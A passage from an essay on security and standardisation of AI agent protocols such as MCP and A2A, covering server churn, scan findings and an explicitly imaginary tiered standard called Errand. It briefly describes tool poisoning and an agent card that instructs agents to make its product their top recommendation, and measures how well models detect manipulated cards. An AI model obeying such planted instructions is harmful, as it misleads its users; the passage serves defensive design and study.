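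The migration may have been slower than it looks, because the two studies counted different things. Guo and colleagues counted clients, while Kraishan counted servers in a registry that opened after MCP had replaced SSE, so it would have held few old servers from the start. Measuring migration properly would require following the same servers from one revision to the next. The servers that still use SSE seem to be neglected. Kraishan's checks flagged a serious weakness in 44% of them, compared with 12% of those using the newer method.

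There is better evidence that servers disappear quickly. Padilla reached 464 servers on 21 July but could no longer reach 193 of them three days later. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing tools, reports that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks. If that rate continued, fewer than a quarter of the servers working at the start would still work after a year.

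The servers that survive also change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest versions. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases the server's address moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but MCP doesn't notify a server's existing clients, and the registry keeps no history of what a server's tools do. An operator can therefore add a protection quickly or remove one without users noticing.

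### Does security cost more if it comes later?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that agent protocols could build up a security deficit that becomes steadily more expensive to fix, through the same mechanism as on the internet. Because of network effects, changing a protocol means persuading many users to move together, and new products have to keep working with old ones in the meantime. Users accustomed to the price of an insecure product are also less willing to pay extra for security than if they had never had the cheaper choice. IPv6 shows how slow a protocol change can be. The IETF standardised it in 1998, and it still reaches only about half of internet users, largely because it isn't compatible with the older system.

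The history also includes a fast replacement. On 1 January 1983 the managers of ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, permanently switched off its original protocol and replaced it with TCP/IP. ARPANET was small and had a single sponsor, the US Department of Defense, but a few years later no one had that kind of control over the internet.

The paper acknowledges that it hasn't shown that MCP has a security deficit. The scans partly fill this gap, since they found many unprotected servers. But a high share of unprotected servers today doesn't prove that securing them will be harder in 2028. Dynamic client registration is better evidence. MCP first recommended it in March 2025, made it a fallback within eight months, and still can't remove it before late July 2027. Compatibility with existing products became a constraint within months, although the 28 months from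 recommendation to earliest removal are short compared with the two decades that the web took to adopt HTTPS.

Agent protocols are growing faster than the early internet did, which makes it riskier to delay stricter rules. After 15 months, MCP had as many potential servers as the internet had connected computers after roughly two decades. A2A still seems to have very few public services, so a stricter rule would break fewer of them now than after a few years of growth like MCP's.

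The small number of clients could make change easier. Guo and colleagues found 8,060 servers but only 341 clients, and some of the companies that make widely used assistants also help run the foundation that hosts MCP. These companies could agree to stop connecting to servers that lack a protection, as browser makers did with HTTP/2. But those browsers could fall back to the older HTTP, while an assistant that refuses a server loses that server's tools. Many companies also build their own agents, which the large assistant makers don't control.

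Rapid turnover helps too, because a server that disappears never has to be upgraded. If the official developer kits and templates came with a safer default, most servers could have it within a year or two because developers keep building new ones. But the servers that last may be the ones that matter most. Padilla rated 41 of the July servers as critically exposed, and only 9 of those (22%) had disappeared three days later, compared with 42% of all servers.

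AI coding agents can now lower the cost of a migration by doing much of the programming. However, programming was seldom the main obstacle in the internet cases. DNSSEC's software, for example, was free but slow to be adopted. The threshold model gives a sense of how much reducing the programming cost would help. In the version where early adopters risk losing contact with everyone else, the first adopter faces a migration cost of 4 and a further 6 in lost contacts, against a benefit of 1. If AI cut the migration cost to 1, the first adopter's shortfall would fall from 9 to 6. The level at which adoption sustains itself would fall from 56% to 37.5%, but nobody would start without outside help.

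Bucknall and colleagues go too far in treating the internet's difficulties as the minimum that agent protocols could face. The internet had neither this turnover nor cheap AI programming, and in its early decades no small group of client makers could push everyone to upgrade. Their warning is strongest for protections that require both sides to change, such as signed messages between agents, and for long-lived servers that many companies depend on. It is weaker for protections a new server can adopt alone, such as refusing callers without credentials.

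Some weaknesses come from the models, so they will remain however early the protocol's designers act. An authenticated server can still send a description that misleads an agent. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to phishing, but point out that people's susceptibility to scams changes little, whereas developers update models every few months. An update could fix a weakness or introduce a new one without any change to the protocol.

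Nobody knows how common such attacks are. Kraishan found no obvious tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, but used checks that would miss disguised instructions. Padilla's software flagged 47 of 414 servers, but Padilla hasn't measured how often it raises false alarms. Reviewers judged 27 of the 310 A2A cards suspicious and one malicious, because it instructed agents to make its own product their top recommendation. A signature would prove who published such a card but wouldn't prevent the publisher from including deceptive content.

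Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also asked nine language models to screen 260 manipulated cards. The best model caught 92.3% and the worst 25.8%. If a standard required hosts to screen cards but set no minimum detection rate, a host could comply by using the worst of these models and miss nearly three out of four manipulated cards.

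## Assigning safety features to tiers in an agent standard

The drafters of a new protocol have no existing products to work around, so they can set all its requirement levels at once. The example here is Errand, an imaginary protocol for passing tasks between companies' agents. Its dates, thresholds and survey figures are imaginary too.

Alice's assistant runs inside a host application and sends tasks, such as paying a plumber, to her bank's server. The agent standard Errand 1.0 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and sorts its safety features into four tiers.

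- Always required: every conforming product has the feature and uses it.
- Conditional: the same duty applies whenever a stated condition holds.
- Dated recommendation: the feature is a SHOULD until a date given in the standard, and a MUST afterwards.
- Extension: a product can omit the feature and still conform.

### Placing the six features

A safety feature's tier depends on how mature the feature is, who suffers without it, whether one side can apply it alone, and whether an outsider can test it.

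| Feature | Tier | Main reasons | Condition or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Always required | Mature, and the server can apply it alone | None |
| Stopping a running task | Always required | Customers bear the harm, and the command is simple | None |
| Authentication of callers | Conditional | Mature, but adds little to a program that only its own computer can reach | The server accepts connections from other machines |
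| Human confirmation | Conditional | The harm is permanent, but constant requests would annoy people | The server won't undo the action free of charge for at least 24 hours |
| Activity records | Dated recommendation | Customers need them, but there is no common format yet | Required from 1 July 2029 |
| Signed agent identity | Extension | Immature, and it may cost users privacy | Review on 1 July 2028 |

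Each feature also needs a rule for dealing with products that lack it, a test and a measure of uptake.

| Feature | If the other side lacks it | Test | Uptake measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | A task that arrives without a list of permissions can only use open operations | Send a read-only task that would have to change a file | Share of servers that refuse the change |
| Stopping a running task | The host withdraws the task's permissions | Stop a ten-minute test task and watch for further actions | Share of servers that take no new action after five seconds |
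| Authentication | The server refuses the call | Send missing, expired and misdirected credentials | Share of servers that refuse all three |
| Human confirmation | The server doesn't act | Request a payment and send no approval | Share of servers that wait |
| Activity records | The host keeps its own record and tells the user that the server offers none | Carry out ten known actions, then ask for the records | Share of servers that return all ten |
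| Signed agent identity | Ordinary authentication applies, unless the server's public description demands a signature | Send a signature made with the wrong key | Share of tasks for which the server refuses a bad signature |

Permissions are in the top tier because broad access makes other faults more harmful. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read and write all of a user's repositories. A malicious tool could copy private code into a public repository without the user noticing. In Errand, each task has a list of permitted operations, so a task to summarise one repository couldn't open another.

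A stop command can't undo finished work. If Alice cancels a trip after the server has booked the flight but before it books the hotel, the server's reply has to list the flight. In July 2026, Pamela Dingle pointed out that starting a session is easy but revoking one is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026). Errand therefore also lets the host withdraw the task's permissions, which blocks the task at any other server it uses.

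There is more agreement on the need for activity records than on their format. NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. At a November 2026 IETF session on auditing agents, participants were still discussing the scope of a possible working group, and the agenda included the difference between logging and auditing. Naveed Ihsanullah had pointed out at the July meeting that credentials expire, so a record that names only a credential may not show later who was responsible for the agent. Errand's records must therefore also name the company responsible for the agent.

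Authentication checks that a caller has a valid credential for Alice's account, while a signed agent identity would also show which agent is calling. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, explains that "which agent" could mean a piece of software or one running copy of it, and that knowing the software does little to help a service decide whether to allow a request. Identifiers could also let different services link one person's activities. Flanagan's example is someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

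### Authentication, from wording to measurement

Errand's rule has three sentences.

> A server that accepts connections from another machine SHALL refuse every operation that lacks a valid credential, unless its public description lists that operation as open. A newly installed server SHALL list no open operations. An operation that changes data SHALL NOT be open.

A tester can check the condition by trying to connect from a second computer. The exception lets a weather service answer anyone if its owner chooses. The NSA warns that a company might put a simple weather server online without restrictions and later reuse it for sensitive data. Under Errand's rule, opening the weather forecast to everyone would not open operations the owner added later. An owner could still list a customer database as open, and no protocol test would detect the mistake, but a regulator could see from the public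 list that the owner had chosen this.

The test consists of four requests.

| Request | Correct response |
|---|---|
| No credential | Refuse |
| Expired credential | Refuse |
| Valid credential for a different server | Refuse |
| Valid credential for this server | Accept |

Without the last request, a server that refuses everybody would pass. In *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Bu (2026) suggests that test evidence for a security claim should include the expected positive result and at least one case that fails. Bu also wants drafters to state what carries each claim, who verifies it, how long it stays valid and what happens if the check fails. For Errand's authentication, a credential in each request carries the claim, which stays valid for one hour. The server verifies the claim and refuses the request if the check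 fails.

The one-hour limit on credentials is a compromise. Anyone who steals an ordinary credential can use it. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), another IETF draft, requires the agent to prove that it also holds a private key, which makes a stolen credential useless on its own. Errand 1.0 leaves this requirement out because every client would have to create and protect a key. A thief could therefore use a stolen credential for up to an hour.

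Errand requires every server to offer a test operation that needs a credential but does nothing, so that researchers can measure uptake without seeming to attack anyone. If 930 of 1,000 randomly chosen servers handle all four requests correctly, the share among all servers is probably between 91% and 95%. A careless operator could protect the test operation and leave real ones exposed, so a certification laboratory would repeat the four requests on real operations, using its own account.

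### Human confirmation, and the limit of outside testing

Before Alice's bank pays the plumber, Errand requires an approval.

1. The assistant requests a payment of €400. The bank's server puts it on hold and replies with a plain description of the payment and a single-use code.
2. The host shows Alice the description and asks for her answer.
3. The host returns the code with her answer. The server pays only if she approved, the amount and recipient are unchanged, and the code is less than 24 hours old.

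If Alice is asleep, the payment waits and the assistant continues with other work. Actions that the server can undo don't need approval, so an assistant could book a hotel room with free cancellation on its own. This also gives companies a reason to offer an undo period, which would help when a hurried user approves a mistake.

Some people would still get too many approval requests, since nobody can reliably take back a sent email. Errand allows standing approvals with limits, such as payments of up to €50 a week to one gardener for two months. The NSA reports that an MCP server a user already trusts can often change what it does or what data it reaches without a new approval. In Errand, a standing approval lapses when the server changes its description of the operation.

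A tester with an ordinary account can check the server's part by withholding the approval, changing €400 to €4,000 after approving, using the code twice, or sending it two days late. The server should reject the payment each time. As in MCP, though, a host that answers "approved" automatically would get the payment through.

| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The server waits for an approval | Anyone with a test account |
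| The approval covers this exact action | Anyone with a test account |
| The host shows the request to the user | A laboratory with a copy of the host |
| A person gave the answer in a disputed case | A court or regulator, using the host's records |
| People notice mistakes in the requests they see | A laboratory with volunteers |

Errand specifies that the host SHALL ask a person, but its conformance test covers only the first two rows. A shared test of the host's screen would be hard to write because, as an IETF blog post notes, communication between people and agents is often specific to the agent.

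Certification can cover the host as sold. A laboratory could install it, leave the settings unchanged, trigger 20 irreversible actions and count how many produce a request. It could then give 50 volunteers 20 requests each, with two mistakes hidden in each set, and require them to catch at least 80 of the 100 mistakes. Volunteers in a laboratory probably pay more attention than people at home, so the result would be a best case.

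A certificate can't show what happened in a particular case, such as when €4,000 left Alice's account. To cover such cases, a law could make the host's maker liable for an irreversible action unless the maker can show that a person approved it. American card networks shifted liability in a similar way to get shops to adopt chip readers. The host's maker is best placed to keep the evidence, but it could also fake records, so a regulator would need the power to inspect its systems.

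### When to raise or lower a tier

Errand's working group surveys uptake every six months. It moves a feature up one tier when two surveys in a row meet both of these conditions:

- at least 90% of tasks come from software that could use the feature, whether or not anyone has turned it on;
- no more than 0.5% of legitimate tasks fail in a trial that enforces the feature.

An extension also needs two independent implementations that work together before it can move up. The table applies the rule to signed agent identity.

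| Survey | Tasks from capable software | Tasks with enforcement | Legitimate tasks that failed in the trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 71% | 4% | 2.1% | Stays an extension |
| December 2028 | 91% | 6% | 0.4% | Meets the conditions once |
| June 2029 | 93% | 6% | 0.3% | Becomes a dated recommendation |

The feature moves up even though servers enforce it for only 6% of tasks. A rule that required high enforcement first would never raise the features that companies neglect, which are the ones that most need a requirement. The 90% condition shows that most products are ready, and the 0.5% condition limits the damage to honest users. Even if no legitimate task fails in the trial, the group needs about 600 tasks to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.5%.

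Activity records become compulsory on 1 July 2029 unless the group postpones the date. It can do so once, by up to a year, if more than 5% of tasks go to servers that can't produce records. It must publish the figures and say which kinds of server can't yet produce them.

The group can also lower a feature's tier. Good reasons would include more than 2% of legitimate tasks still failing after two rounds of fixes, a design flaw that no update can repair, evidence that the feature itself harms people, or a better replacement. For instance, if signed identities let advertisers follow users between services, the group should move that feature back down even if it worked perfectly. Low uptake alone is not a good reason, and neither is a broken encryption method that has a substitute. If the problem affects only some products, the group should exempt just those.

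### What real proposals offer

Nobody seems to have published a tiered scheme with dates like Errand's, but a drafter could reuse parts of several real proposals.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols. Its work on identity is still at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper that consists largely of questions, such as how a company might identify its agents and what support it sees for MCP. NIST took comments until 2 April, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. By October, NIST staff had published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

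Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* says NIST wants to adapt existing identity standards, such as OAuth, instead of writing new ones. The project would also study logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority. Errand's tier placements are consistent with this approach, since its authentication and permissions can use OAuth.

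NSA's more practical guidance, released on 20 May 2026, recommends confining each tool to a restricted environment, signing messages, logging tool calls and scanning company networks for MCP servers that don't require a login. NSA based it on the November 2025 version of MCP and wrote it mainly for organisations that use the protocol. The recommendations have no requirement levels or deadlines, so a company with a limited budget has to decide for itself which to follow first.

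The draft by King and colleagues comes closest to a set of tiers, because it uses MUST, SHOULD and MAY throughout.

| Subject | King and colleagues | Errand |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the particular agent | MUST | Extension |
| Showing both the agent and the person it acts for | MUST, when the agent acts for someone | Part of the identity extension |
| Credentials that expire | MUST, and SHOULD last hours or days | MUST, after one hour |
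| Records of audited actions | Gateways between organisations SHOULD produce them | SHOULD, then MUST from July 2029 |
| A shared service that stores tamper-evident records | Optional | Not included |

The two differ most on identity because the draft covers agents that work across separately managed organisations, such as two companies and their cloud providers. A bank accepting orders from another firm's agent has good reason to ask which agent is calling, but a shopper's assistant comparing kettles doesn't, so Errand could keep identity as an extension and let the banking industry make it compulsory in a profile. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so neither this one, which expired in September 2026, nor Bu's has the IETF's endorsement.

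In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) looked for what existing protocols can't express. They gave MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and two others up to two points for each of six abilities: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, escalating to a human, and audit. MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12, and ACP scored 2.

These scores are low partly because of what the researchers measured. They wanted to know whether a group of agents could govern itself, for example by voting, and Alice's assistant doesn't need that to pay a plumber. Only two of the features they looked for, human escalation and audit, overlap with Errand's six. They found escalation in none of the five protocols, although they acknowledge that an MCP server can ask the user for input. They required a protocol to define when a decision must go to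 a human authority and how it gets there. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines escalation more loosely and treats it as part of how A2A works. Errand's 24-hour undo rule would define when an individual action must go to a human.

Kang and Diponegoro also found that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A in more than six months, even though its extension system could support one. Because allowing an extension doesn't ensure that anyone will write it, Errand puts a review date on signed identity. They add that A2A's traceability extension links related messages but doesn't provide tamper-evident records for audits. Xiong and colleagues likewise expect companies to need fuller records than A2A guarantees, because it lets agents hide their internal plans and tools from one another.

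No single organisation could issue all of Errand's features. Slides from the July IETF meeting assign agent identity to one working group and authorization to another, and a third was being considered for discovery, which is how agents find each other. MCP and A2A belong to the Linux Foundation, and the organisers noted that they could coordinate with that work but "cannot direct it". Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the IETF and the web's standards body, W3C, than one might expect. This division is reasonable, but someone still has to decide how the parts fit together and which are compulsory.

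### Does any law or purchasing rule name an agent protocol?

As of early December 2026, no law, officially cited EU standard or general government purchasing rule appears to name MCP, A2A or another agent protocol. The official documents that discuss MCP are advisory. NSA's guidance covers national security systems and defence contractors, among others. An agency could copy the recommendations into a contract, but the guidance doesn't require it to. The IETF drafts are even less suitable for a contract, because the IETF says drafts should be cited only as work in progress.

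Governments also lack a common identity scheme to ask suppliers to use. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) cites the US official Doug Cossa as saying that federal agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

Laws can still apply to agents without naming a protocol. Kang and Diponegoro cite the EU's AI Act and American banking guidance as rules that call for auditability, human oversight and accountability. An EU standard for a product such as a browser could also cover an agent built into it. These rules concern the finished system, so a bank couldn't satisfy them just by showing that its agent uses A2A.

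Buyers who don't want to wait can put requirements in their own contracts, but they should name the feature as well as the protocol. A contract that requires only "an MCP-compliant server" allows one with no login, because authorization is optional in MCP. A better clause would specify the MCP revision date, require authorization for every operation that isn't public, and let the buyer run the four authentication requests before paying.

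### How the main objections would change the tiers

| Objection | Change to Errand if the working group accepts it |
|---|---|
| It is too early to standardise | Activity records lose their date and become an extension. Confirmation applies only to payments |
| Small developers can't comply | The deadline for records moves to 12 months after a free developer kit supports them |
| Passing the tests gives false assurance | The host's duty to ask a person moves from the standard to a certification scheme |
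| Large companies gain power | Signed identity can never become compulsory, and servers can't refuse callers for lacking it |

There is good evidence that parts of this field aren't ready to be standardized. At the July IETF meeting, 154 people wanted to form a working group on agent communication and 51 did not, but only 38 thought its proposed scope was right and 124 disagreed. While 137 people were willing to write or review documents, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. Some of the others may not be software developers, but the imbalance resembles that of OSI, whose committees wrote specifications faster than companies could implement them. Stephen Farrell argued that passing authorization information between agents is very complicated, that nobody has shown how to do it safely, and that the IETF could wait for others to produce a working example. MCP also removed its sessions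 that month, so a standard that relied on them would have been out of date almost immediately.

This objection is weak against authentication or limited permissions, which other internet services have used for decades. It is much stronger against signed identity, which Errand already treats as an extension. The objection is harder to judge for activity records, but the two-year date seems worth keeping because the rule requires only that customers can get their records and lets the format change, and because the group can postpone the date.

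Small developers would find six safety features expensive to build from scratch, but a shared standard can also save them work. Suhas Nandakumar told the IETF meeting that dozens of agent frameworks each have their own way of connecting, which forces developers to write custom links. Connecting 10 frameworks to 20 services takes 200 custom links, but only 30 implementations of a shared protocol. Tying the deadline for records to a free kit is a fair concession, because it delays the duty only until small developers can meet it cheaply. Exempting small servers from authentication would be a mistake, because a two-person company can expose as many customer records as a large one.

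Human confirmation carries a serious risk of false assurance. A buyer who reads that a host "conforms to Errand" may assume that it always asks the user, though the conformance test can't show this. Bu proposes labelling every security claim as specified, planned, inherited from another document or assumed, and forbids drafters from presenting a planned feature as a current guarantee. Activity records need similar care, because a record doesn't prove that the action was authorised or that the records are complete. The working group should accept the objection about false assurance. Errand would then guarantee only that servers wait for an approval, and the certificate would show whether anyone had tested the host.

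The worry about large companies is strongest for signed identity. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and never shows its user ads threatens some existing businesses. If every agent had to identify itself, a shop could accept only agents from companies it had deals with and call this a security policy. A few products already have a strong position. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted MCP.

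Errand's rule for raising a tier would add to this advantage. If two companies' hosts sent 92% of tasks, they could meet the 90% condition by themselves, and everyone else would then have to follow. The group can prevent this by also requiring that at least half of independently made hosts support the feature. A permanent ban on compulsory identity goes too far, because a bank may need to know which company's agent is moving money. A narrower rule would let a server demand a signed identity only for operations that need human confirmation, and require the server to accept any agent whose signature passes the published test.
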